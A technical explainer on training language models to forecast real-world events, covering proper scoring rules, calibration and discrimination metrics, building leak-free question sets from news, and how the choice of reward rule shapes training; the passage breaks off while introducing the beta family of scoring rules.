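# Training language models to forecast real-world events from news and yes-or-no outcomes

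## What the model is asked for and how its probabilities are scored

Forecasting an event means stating in advance how likely it is. Statisticians forecast quantities with long records, such as electricity demand, by extrapolating from past data. Elections, court rulings and ceasefires offer little such data, so people forecast them by judgment, reading the news, recalling how similar cases ended and settling on a probability. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, point out that this work can be slow and expensive, which is a reason to hand some of it to a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate text. Without training in forecasting, these models do it badly. Halawi and colleagues tested fourteen of them without giving them any news, and most did about as well as someone who answers 50% to every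 question, or worse.

Several groups have since tried to train models to forecast. They show a model the news up to some date and a question about a later event, let it reason and state a probability, and adjust it according to what happened, without grading the reasoning. This adjustment is a kind of fine-tuning, or further training of a model that can already read and write.

### A question from December 2025

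*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) prints one of its questions in full. The question is whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. The forecast date is December 3, 2025, and the model may not see anything published later. The answer is yes only if authorised representatives of both governments sign a written agreement and official sources or major news outlets confirm it. An informal understanding or a one-sided pause in the fighting does not count.

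Summaries of ten news articles from November 21 to December 2 follow the question, and they give conflicting evidence. President Trump spoke of a few remaining points of disagreement, and an American official said Ukraine had accepted a deal with only minor details open. But Russia's foreign minister called talk of an agreement premature, the Kremlin ruled out major concessions, and Putin said fighting would end only if Ukrainian troops withdrew from territory they held. The instructions require the model to take established facts as true, weigh other people's predictions as evidence, and finish with a number between 0 and 1.

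The paper prints the input but not a model's answer, so the answers here are illustrations. A model might reason that the optimism comes mostly from Washington, that Moscow has accepted nothing, and that 87 days is little time to draft and sign a document while the two sides still disagree about territory. It might then give a probability of 8%. The reasoning and the number together are called a rollout. Language models choose their words partly at random, so in a second rollout on the same question the model could give more weight to the American statements and answer 30%.

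No agreement came before the deadline, so the outcome is 0. Four days before the deadline, the talks had still not settled territory or security guarantees, according to Semafor's *No end in sight for Ukraine war at four-year mark* (2026). A three-day ceasefire in May fell outside the window, and *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026) reported continued fighting along the front line during it.

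### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. The 8% answer scores 0.0064 and the 30% answer scores 0.09. If the two governments had signed, the same answers would have scored 0.85 and 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is why many studies treat 0.25 as the score of a forecaster with no skill.

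The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Higher log scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. Because no ceasefire was signed, the 8% answer scores ln 0.92, or −0.08, and the 30% answer scores −0.36. If one had been signed, they would have scored −2.53 and −1.20. The worst Brier score is 1, but the log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues therefore limit every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999 before scoring it, so no readable forecast can score below about −6.9.

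Training algorithms maximize reward, but lower Brier scores are better, so researchers who use the Brier score as a reward reverse its sign. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) does this and also sets a reward for responses that never give a number. One version gives −1, the same as the worst possible forecast, and a milder version gives −0.25, the same as a 50% forecast.

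Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose questions often have several possible answers, adds up the squared differences over all the answers. On a yes-or-no question, this sum counts the same error twice, once for "yes" and once for "no", so it is double the score defined above.

Both scores have a property that makes them suitable for training. Suppose that, on the evidence available, the event has a chance q of happening, and the forecaster reports p. With probability q the Brier score will be (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it will be p². The expected score is

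q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so reporting q gives the best expected score. A score with this property is strictly proper. Ye and colleagues state the general condition that reporting the true chances, whatever they are, gives a better expected score than any other report. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero also gives p = q.

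Absolute error, the distance between p and y, fails the test because its expected value, q + p(1 − 2q), is a straight line in p and is therefore lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. The table gives the expected scores when the true chance is 70%.

| Report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
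| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the best report is 100%, so a model fully optimized for it would claim certainty about everything more likely than not. The two proper scores, Brier and log, share the same best report but penalize other reports differently. The Brier score penalizes 50% and 90% equally, while the log score penalizes the overconfident 90% more. Other strictly proper rules weight errors in other ways, and the choice of rule affects what a model learns.

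In this calculation, q is the chance of the event given what the forecaster has read. Someone in the Kremlin might have known in December that no signature was coming, but a model given ten news summaries did not have that information. It would not improve its expected score by reporting more certainty than the summaries support.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Turtel and colleagues sort forecasts into ten bins by stated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

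ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |share that happened − average forecast|

On 965 held-out questions, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had an ECE of 0.110 before any fine-tuning, an average gap of 11 percentage points. ECE is reliable only with many questions. If a bin holds 30 questions and the true frequency is 70%, chance alone shifts the observed share by nearly seven points on average, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster shows some error on a small test.

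A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Of those 965 questions, 28.5% resolved yes, so answering 28.5% to every one would have given an ECE of zero while assigning a ceasefire the same chance as an election result or a rise in inflation. Such a forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC). It equals the chance that a randomly picked event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly picked event that did not, with ties counting as half. The constant forecaster gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Untrained GPT-OSS-120B got 0.725. AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC-ROC unchanged.

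Always forecasting the base rate, 28.5%, is also a harder baseline to beat than always forecasting 50%. Its Brier score on these questions would be 0.285 × 0.715, or 0.204, rather than 0.25. The untrained model's score of 0.186 is well below 0.25 but only 0.018 below 0.204. The best model after training scores 0.165, which roughly doubles that margin. A constant forecaster would need to know the base rate beforehand, but the training questions would have supplied a close estimate, since 27.0% of them resolved yes.

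Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, put the goal as forecasts that are as sharp as possible while staying calibrated, where a sharp forecast is one close to 0 or 1. The Brier score takes in both qualities at once, and a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

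Computing the parts starts with grouping all questions that received the same forecast. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. Despite the name, it measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate, and it is large when the forecaster has told likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so no forecaster can change it.

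For example, a forecaster answers twenty questions. It gives 80% for ten of them, and seven resolve yes. It gives 20% for the other ten, and one resolves yes. The base rate is 8 in 20, or 0.4, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. In both groups the forecast is 0.1 away from the share that resolved yes, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Those shares, 0.7 and 0.1, are each 0.3 from the base rate, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16, and averaging the twenty squared errors gives the same number. The table compares this forecaster with three others on the same twenty questions.

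| Forecasts for the two groups | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 70% and 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The last three forecasters sort the questions equally well and differ only in the probabilities they assign. Errors in those probabilities are comparatively easy to correct, because a fixed rule (say, replacing every 80% with 70%) turns the second forecaster into the third. No such rule helps the first, who has not told the questions apart. Ye and colleagues apply Murphy's split to trained models to find out whether a change in training damaged the stated probabilities or the sorting. They group similar forecasts into bins because real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so the parts add up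 to the overall score only approximately.

### What one outcome can teach

All of these measures are averages over many questions, but training has to start from single outcomes, and a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. The right forecast for a six is one in six, but it never gets the top score, and an overconfident forecast of 100% scores higher on one roll in six.

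The same thing happens with less extreme forecasts. Suppose the true chance of an event is 70%, and one rollout forecasts 70% while another forecasts 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01, so the 90% forecast scores better. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.81, and the 70% forecast scores better. On average, the 70% forecast does worse by 0.08 on seven questions out of ten and better by 0.32 on the other three. This gives it an average advantage of 0.04 per question, but results vary so much that it takes about 85 such questions for the advantage to be two standard errors above zero. Distinguishing a 70% forecast from a 75% forecast this way takes over 1,300.

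Levy tested how much the noise in yes-or-no outcomes matters by simulating it with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. He trained three copies of a small model. The first learned from the answers themselves. For the second, each answer was treated as a percentage chance and replaced with 0 or 100 by a single random draw, just as a real event either happens or doesn't. The third was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. The first copy gave the original answer about 75% of the time and the third about 67%. The second did so about 65% of the time, averaged over several runs of 512 examples, so training on noisy outcomes was on average worse than rewarding format alone. Levy had earlier trained models on real questions and their outcomes, and those models came to answer 50% to everything. He thinks noise was the likely cause.

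These experiments don't settle whether the approach works, because they were small and noise was not their only problem. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using standard-deviation normalisation, a training step that later work showed to distort probabilities, and judges that it weakened the outcome-based results. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) did obtain a better forecaster from outcomes alone, using ten times as many questions (5,120) and omitting that step. It drew four rollouts per question and compared each with the average of the four, which cancels the luck that all four share but not the bias towards boldness within a single question. When the event happens, the highest of the four forecasts is still reinforced most, and only other questions, where a similar event did not happen, can correct it.

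### Past events as future ones

Training therefore requires thousands of questions with known outcomes, and waiting for that many new outcomes would take months or years. Researchers can avoid the wait with language models, though not with human forecasters, because a model's training text ends at some date, its knowledge cutoff, and the original model cannot have read about anything later. For example, Halawi and colleagues collected a question about whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before May 1, 2023, which it did on April 20. A model whose training text ends in 2022 can still make a real forecast of that launch, and researchers can score its answer immediately, but a model whose training text runs into 2024 may remember the launch instead of forecasting it.

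Developers do not always state a model's training cutoff exactly. Ye and colleagues instead used the release date of their model, GLM-4.5-Air, which was July 28, 2025, and set their first forecast date at August 1. This is a cautious choice, because the released model cannot have been trained on text written after that date.

The cutoff limits only what the model learned in training. The news that researchers give it must also stop at the forecast date, and a model with free access to the internet could look up the answer. Xu and colleagues distinguish parametric leakage, where the outcome was in the training text, from feature leakage, where it appears in the evidence given to the model. A set of questions also becomes less useful over time, because newer models may have been trained on the outcomes. Autocast, published by Andy Zou and colleagues in 2022, was an early test that paired forecasting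 questions with dated news. By the time Halawi and colleagues began their work, models' cutoffs were later than its questions, so they had to gather new ones.

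## Building training questions from news without revealing the answer

Question sets go out of date, so training a new model usually requires new questions. Researchers can take human-written questions from prediction markets or have a language model write questions from the news.

### Market questions and generated questions

On a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. Polymarket and Kalshi take real money, while Manifold uses play money. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments with similar questions. These questions suit training because their writers don't know the outcome and publish the rules for deciding it in advance. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* drew 10,000 training questions from Polymarket.

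Far fewer questions remain when they all have to postdate a recent model. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 Polymarket events. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) had 680 questions for its main training stage, even after adding generated questions to those from Polymarket and Kalshi.

Market questions also cover a narrow range of subjects. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasting, are about sports. Manifold has many personal questions, such as whether the writer will go to the gym today. More than half of the questions that resolved there in each month of late 2024 had fewer than twelve forecasters. Dropping questions with so few forecasters removes the personal ones but also many sound ones, especially those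 that resolve quickly.

Training questions can also come from public databases. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using them along with markets and news. Databases supply outcomes automatically, but the questions are repetitive. Half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two templates.

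News offers more variety, and language models can turn it into questions cheaply. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, spent about $2,200 on OpenForesight, a training set of 52,183 questions, or about four cents a question. Generated questions are skewed too, towards whatever the chosen newspapers cover. Forbes and the Hindustan Times supplied 77% of the articles behind OpenForesight. Researchers can correct part of this skew by selecting among the questions afterwards. *FutureWorld* (2026), a system that generates questions about future events, typically starts with about 2,000 usable candidates and keeps 500, chosen to balance the subjects and avoid near-duplicates.

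### Questions written before the outcome

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues collect English-language news articles published up to a forecast date and drop any whose publication time is missing or ambiguous. They use only the remaining articles to generate yes-or-no questions, each about an event whose outcome should become known after that date.

The predictor, the model being trained, receives the question and only news published up to the forecast date. A separate model, the resolver, uses later news and archives to determine whether the event happened. The resolver is Gemini-2.5-Flash, and it is not trained. The researchers discard questions it cannot settle with high confidence, and they use the date of the earliest source that supports the outcome as the time of resolution.

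The resolver never sees the forecasts or judges the predictor's reasoning. If a language model graded the reasoning, the predictor could learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. The resolver can still add noise by assigning the wrong outcome to a question, but the predictor's writing cannot cause these mistakes.

This procedure produced 5,620 questions, including 500 for testing. The forecasting company Mantic used a similar procedure to generate about 10,000 questions on whether an event will occur before a given date, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

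A question writer who doesn't know the outcome can still write a bad question. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that models without web access wrote plausible questions with false premises, such as one about a space mission that the organizers had already postponed. They therefore gave the question-writing models a search tool and had separate models rate every question for quality, ambiguity and whether an automatic resolver could settle it. Only questions with the top rating on all three passed. The researchers kept 1,499 of the 14,073 questions they generated from 2,500 news articles and company analyses.

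### Questions written from the outcome

Chandak and colleagues built OpenForesight by having a model read articles that report events and write questions that the articles answer. For example, an article about a vote in Ukraine's parliament led to the question of who would become prime minister by July 17, 2025, and the answer was Yulia Svyrydenko. Each question comes with a short background, a deadline, a source for resolving it and the expected form of the answer.

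Most of these questions are free-form: the answer is a name or short phrase instead of yes or no. The forecaster gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right. The article contains the outcome, so no resolver is needed. But the model writing the question has just read the answer and can reveal it in the question, so most of the pipeline consists of checks.

| Step | Questions left |
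|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 writes three questions for each of 248,321 articles | 744,963 |
| Llama-4-Maverick checks that the question looks forward and that the article settles it | 295,274 |
| Llama-4-Maverick picks the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Rewriting, then a text search, removes wording that reveals the answer | 150,500 |
| A filter removes questions with unsuitable answers, chiefly numbers | 62,279 |
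| A date filter keeps questions that resolve after January 1, 2024 | 52,183 |

DeepSeek-v3 is instructed not to reveal the answer, but more than 40% of the questions that reached the rewriting step contained it word for word. A line such as "full name, for example Yulia Svyrydenko" would give the answer away. Llama-4-Maverick replaces such details with generic ones or rejects the question, which eliminated about 90% of these leaks. An exact text search then discards questions that still contain the answer. Most questions could be repaired, so this step removed fewer than 7,000. An exact search cannot catch a paraphrase of the answer or a background that leaves only one plausible candidate.

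To check the questions, the researchers gave Qwen3-32B each one together with its source article. It answered 95% correctly, so the recorded answers mostly agree with the articles. This check doesn't show whether the wording of a question hints at its answer, because a model that has the article can answer without hints.

### What the filtering changed

Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the filtering improves training. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well.

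The first copy learned from 30,000 unfiltered questions and became worse at forecasting than before training. The researchers suspect that it learned to find the answer in the wording, which doesn't work on questions without such clues. The second copy learned from 30,000 questions with only the give-away wording removed, and it improved. The third learned from 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. It beat the second on both accuracy and the quality of its probabilities, with a third as many training steps. *Curating the Future*, the paper's 2026 conference version, also reports in its abstract that training directly on the generated questions lowers performance.

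The first comparison is cleaner than the second because the 10,000 filtered questions all came from Forbes, so the third copy differed from the second in its news source as well as its filtering. The researchers made such comparisons on a small validation set of 207 questions from the Guardian. Still, the fact that a model got worse after training on 30,000 examples is strong evidence that more data does not make up for leaked answers, at least in free-form questions, where the answer is a string of text that can appear in the background.

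### Yes-or-no or free-form questions

Chandak and colleagues prefer free-form questions to yes-or-no ones. They argue that bad reasoning still has about a 50% chance of reaching the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and that training then reinforces it. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection. Typical base rates make the problem worse, because if 27% of questions resolve yes, a model that always answers no is right 73% of the time. A free-form question, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, is much harder to answer correctly by luck.

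Chandak and colleagues compare the two types of question in an appendix, training Qwen3-8B on the same number of questions each time. They score free-form answers with an adapted Brier score. A correct answer with probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so higher scores are better.

| Training questions | Free-form score on Guardian questions | Yes-or-no questions from Metaculus |
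|---|---|---|
| None | −0.009 | starting level |
| 20,000 yes-or-no | 0.004 | better |
| 10,000 of each type | 0.065 | better |
| 20,000 free-form | 0.086 | no improvement |

Training on free-form or yes-or-no questions mainly improved results on questions of the same type, and training on both gave the best compromise. For their final model, the researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to the 52,000 free-form ones. They kept the two types in separate batches because random mixing would have left, on average, fewer than ten yes-or-no questions in a batch of 256.

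The comparison does not isolate the effect of question type. The yes-or-no questions came from Manifold and covered the previous five years, while the free-form questions came from Forbes articles. Qwen3-8B's pretraining data probably included many of the older Manifold outcomes, which would make those questions poor practice for forecasting.

Other groups have improved models with yes-or-no questions alone. Turtel and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's Brier score on Metaculus questions by 27% with *Future-as-Label*. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* lowered the Brier score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.215 to 0.190, with seven forecasts combined. Thinking Machines reports that Mantic raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

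These groups tested on yes-or-no questions too, so their results fit the appendix comparison. They also show the limits of the objection. Poor reasoning can score well on one question by luck, but better probabilities score better over many questions under a proper scoring rule, so a large training set can make up for the weak signal in each outcome. None of this is a reason to avoid training on yes-or-no questions when the goal is yes-or-no forecasts.

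### How later information gets in

Even when a question doesn't reveal its answer, the news articles supplied with it can. Old news is often retrieved using a search engine's date filter, but web pages change after publication. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this method on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They limited Google results to pages from before each question opened and had a language model rate each page for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page directly stated the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

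The pages leaked later information in several ways. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, had kept adding launches until 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea contained no later facts, but a box of related stories next to it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by not mentioning an event. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

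El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on forecasts, using 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. GPT-OSS-120B had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. These questions were the worst cases, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. Leaky pages make a forecaster look better in a test than it is. In training, they would probably reward the model for looking up an outcome instead of estimating its chance, as unfiltered questions did with Qwen3-8B.

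The best protection against leaks is an archive of pages that a crawler saved at the time. Chandak and colleagues use the news archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that stores copies of web pages, and give the model no articles from the month before a question resolves. An archive keeps later edits out of the pages, but later events can still affect how a search ranks them. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked prominently, although few people abroad had heard of it then. A search program trained on later text can skew the ranking of archived articles in the same way. Ranking by word counts, or with an older program, would avoid the problem but may find worse articles.

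Having a model read the search results and remove those with information from after the cutoff is a weaker safeguard. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit in which 137 of 10,000 results that had passed such a filter (1.37%) still stated facts from after the cutoff. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that reads ten results per question would see at least one leak on about 13% of questions, though not every late fact reveals the outcome.

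Publication dates are unreliable even when a page hasn't been changed. El Lahib and colleagues found a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. In the archive behind *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), which covers June 2024 to September 2025, the articles' own dates run from 1995 to 2029. *The Corroboration Illusion* instead uses the time at which the crawler saved each article. That time can be later than the true publication date but not earlier than the text, so using it may exclude some eligible articles but won't admit text written after the cutoff. *Future-as-Label* relies on publishers' timestamps, which don't provide this protection.

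News articles can also appear long after the events they report. If a newspaper reports in June on an appointment made in March, a question written from that article will have a June deadline, and the model may receive an April article that names the winner. For the training set, Chandak and colleagues set the deadline no later than the article's publication date and made no further checks because of the cost. For their test set, they used a model with web search to find when each outcome first became known. That date was within a month of the date taken from the article for only about 70% of the questions. If the training questions are similar, the model may receive articles that reveal the answer to many of them despite the one-month gap.

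### When the choice of questions gives the answer away

Keeping only resolved questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer must be no. For most questions of the form "will X happen before Y", early resolution instead reveals that the answer is yes. For example, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only if the war happens. They found that questions of this kind made up at least 3.8% of Halawi and colleagues' dataset. A model trained on them can learn that a distant deadline means yes, which is false of questions that are still open.

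The safeguard is to keep a question only if its deadline has passed, whether it resolved yes or no. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* applies this rule to its test set but does not mention it for its training questions.

Questions written from articles about the outcome can also reveal the answer through their wording, because newspapers report what happened and rarely what did not. Paleka and colleagues cite a generated question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would ask unless it had happened. To measure how much such wording reveals, they trained a small 2021 language model to answer questions from their text alone, after balancing the answers so that guessing would be right half the time. The model was right more than 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions that Hui Dai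 and colleagues had generated from news, compared with 55% on human-written questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold.

Adding altered copies of the questions that resolve the other way helps partially, but Paleka and colleagues found that these were often oddly specific too. Free-form questions reveal less, because asking who will become prime minister does not give away the name. Writing questions from news published before the outcome, as in *Future-as-Label*, avoids the problem.

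### What the model already knows and learns along the way

A model's training data may include events after its stated knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, and its answer identified no such meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, though it might have guessed this from earlier reports of the plans. They recommend using the model's release date as the limit instead, as Ye and colleagues did, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff.

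*Future-as-Label* and OpenForesight both use Qwen3 models, which came out in April 2025 and have no official training-data cutoff. Both training sets include events from before that release, so some of the outcomes may have been in the text that Qwen3 learned from. This mostly wastes questions in training, but it can inflate test results, so Chandak and colleagues test only on events from May 2025 onwards. The tests in *Future-as-Label* begin earlier, in February.

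Training questions can also leak answers to each other. For example, training a model on who won an election gives it information about who won the earlier primaries. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* trains on each question once, in date order, and reports that repeated passes led to severe memorizing of outcomes. Chandak and colleagues made five passes through OpenForesight and saw no notable difference between date order and random order. The two studies used different models and questions, so it is unclear how much the order matters in general. Date order also limits the model to practising short-range forecasts, because it has always been trained on the latest outcomes.

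The same concern applies to the split between training and test questions. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* starts its test forecasts after the last training question has resolved. *Future-as-Label* splits its questions by forecast date, training on those up to January 30, 2025 and testing on those from February 1. Some questions take several weeks to resolve, so late-January training questions can resolve during the test period.

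Forecasting events that are still open removes most of these routes for the answer to leak. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* lets its model search the live web but uses only questions that resolve after the searching ends. The drawbacks are a small training set and a wait for every outcome.

### Wrong outcomes and uneven base rates

Some recorded outcomes are wrong. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent look up each answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided when they disagreed. A human expert checked 100 of the questions. Two had the wrong answer, and two more had been given an answer when they should have been voided, for instance because the source named in the rules never published the figure. From this sample, the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. About 4% of their questions needed voiding,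 compared with about 8% on Metaculus, so carefully generated questions can be as clear as human-written ones. The Gemini agents alone would not have voided any questions.

Wrong outcomes change what an honest score rewards. If a share η of outcomes is flipped at random and an event has a true chance q, the record will say yes with probability

q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η

When some outcomes are recorded wrongly, the forecast with the best expected score is the chance that the recorded outcome is yes, rather than the event's true chance q. If 2% of outcomes are wrong, the best forecast for an event with a 1% chance is about 3%. Paleka and colleagues derive a related result for the log score. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of outcomes is wrong, a forecaster does better by raising every forecast below 2η/(1 + 2η) to that level and lowering the highest forecasts to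 match. At 2% errors the limit is 3.8%. The average benefit is tiny, but a single wrong record can greatly worsen a confident forecaster's log score.

Most datasets also contain more questions that resolved no than yes. The share resolving yes was 27% in Turtel and colleagues' larger training set, 29% in Bosse and colleagues' and 15% among the market questions in *The Corroboration Illusion*. A model can therefore easily learn to lean towards no early in training. On Mantic's test tournament, answering every question with 18.8%, the previous tournament's base rate, earns 22.3 points, more than half the score of untrained GPT-OSS-120B.

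The base rate a model learns from its training questions stays accurate as long as later questions have a similar rate. A model that has learned to expect "yes" 27% of the time will start about twelve points too high on questions where the rate is 15%. Deleting "no" questions until the set is balanced makes this worse, because the model then learns that half of all such events happen.

### A checklist for a new dataset

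- Choose forecast dates after the release date of the model in training, or at least several months after its stated cutoff.
- Supply news from a stored archive, use the date on which a crawler saved each article, and leave a gap before the resolution date.
- Write questions from news that precedes the outcome. If the answer comes from a later article, search the background and the rules for it, and find out when the outcome first became public.
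- Keep only questions whose deadlines have passed, including those that resolved early.
- Train a small classifier on the questions without any news. If it does much better than the base rate, the wording is giving answers away.
- Have a separate model decide the outcomes without seeing the forecasts, and check at least 100 of them by hand.
- Remove near-duplicates, and record the base rate and the mix of subjects.
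- Start the test forecasts after the last training question has resolved.

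## Choosing the scoring rule used as the reward

Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to the honest probability, so a model that learned the honest probability for every question would give the same forecasts whichever rule trained it. Real training stops long before that because it has a limited number of questions and steps, and each update changes the model's answers to many questions at once. The order in which errors shrink depends on how steeply the reward changes with the forecast, which differs greatly among proper rules.

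### Slopes

Suppose a model gives probability p = 1% to an event that then happens. The Brier reward is −(1 − p)², and its slope, the rate at which it rises with p, is 2(1 − p), or 1.98. The log reward is ln p, and its slope is 1/p, or 100. If the event doesn't happen, the slope is −0.02 for the Brier reward and −1.01 for the log reward. Under either rule, the slopes average to zero when the true chance is 1%, because one large positive slope in a hundred cancels ninety-nine small negative ones.

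A general formula covers all smooth proper rules. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use it in a proof about models that state how sure they are of their answers. For a reward, it reads

slope = w(p) × (y − p)

The error, y − p, is the same under every rule, and only the nonnegative weight w(p) differs. For the Brier reward, the weight is 2 at every probability. For the log reward, it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. The choice of rule therefore determines how much each question counts in training, given the probability the model currently assigns to it.

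The same difference appears when training compares rollouts. Suppose two rollouts forecast 1% and 10% on one question, two others forecast 40% and 60% on another, and both events happen. Under the Brier reward, the better rollout wins by 0.17 on the first question and by 0.20 on the second, so the questions count about equally. Under the log reward the margins are 2.30 and 0.41, so the first question counts nearly six times as much. (Standard-deviation normalisation would rescale these margins, which is one reason forecasting studies now tend to omit it.)

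Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained models to answer factual and mathematical questions and state their confidence. Stating confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward under every reward function they used, but some of the functions penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others do the reverse. The trained models tended to err in the direction that their reward penalized less.

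### What clipping does to the log score

The weight of the log reward grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues clip forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the slope to 1,000. The slope is zero outside that range, so forecasts of 0.001 and 0 get the same reward.

Clipping also removes most of the penalty for calling an unlikely event impossible. If an event has a 0.5% chance, a forecast of 0% scores, after clipping, only 0.004 below a forecast of 0.5% on average.

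Setting a minimum reward, instead of a minimum forecast probability, can make a dishonest forecast score better on average than an honest one. Levy set the minimum reward at −5. When the target is a yes-or-no outcome, a forecast of 0% then earns 0 if the event does not happen and −5 if it does. For any event with a true chance below about 1.8%, forecasting 0% earns a higher average reward than forecasting the true chance. Levy's main experiments avoided this problem because their targets were market prices, and a forecast of 0% scores −5 against any price above zero. Ye and colleagues, who used the log score only in a side experiment, likewise note that a version with a probability floor is no longer exactly proper over the full range.

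### The spherical and beta rules

Turtel and colleagues compared the Brier and log rewards with three less common ones. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by the length of the forecast, treated as an arrow with coordinates p and 1 − p:

Spherical score = (yp + (1 − y)(1 − p)) ÷ √(p² + (1 − p)²)

The spherical score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Differentiating it gives a weight of 1/(p² + (1 − p)²)^1.5, which is nearly three times as large at 50% as at 0% or 100%, so the score puts moderate emphasis on uncertain questions.

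The beta family works the other way round. The designer picks the weights and derives the score from them:

w(p) = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) ÷ B(a, b)

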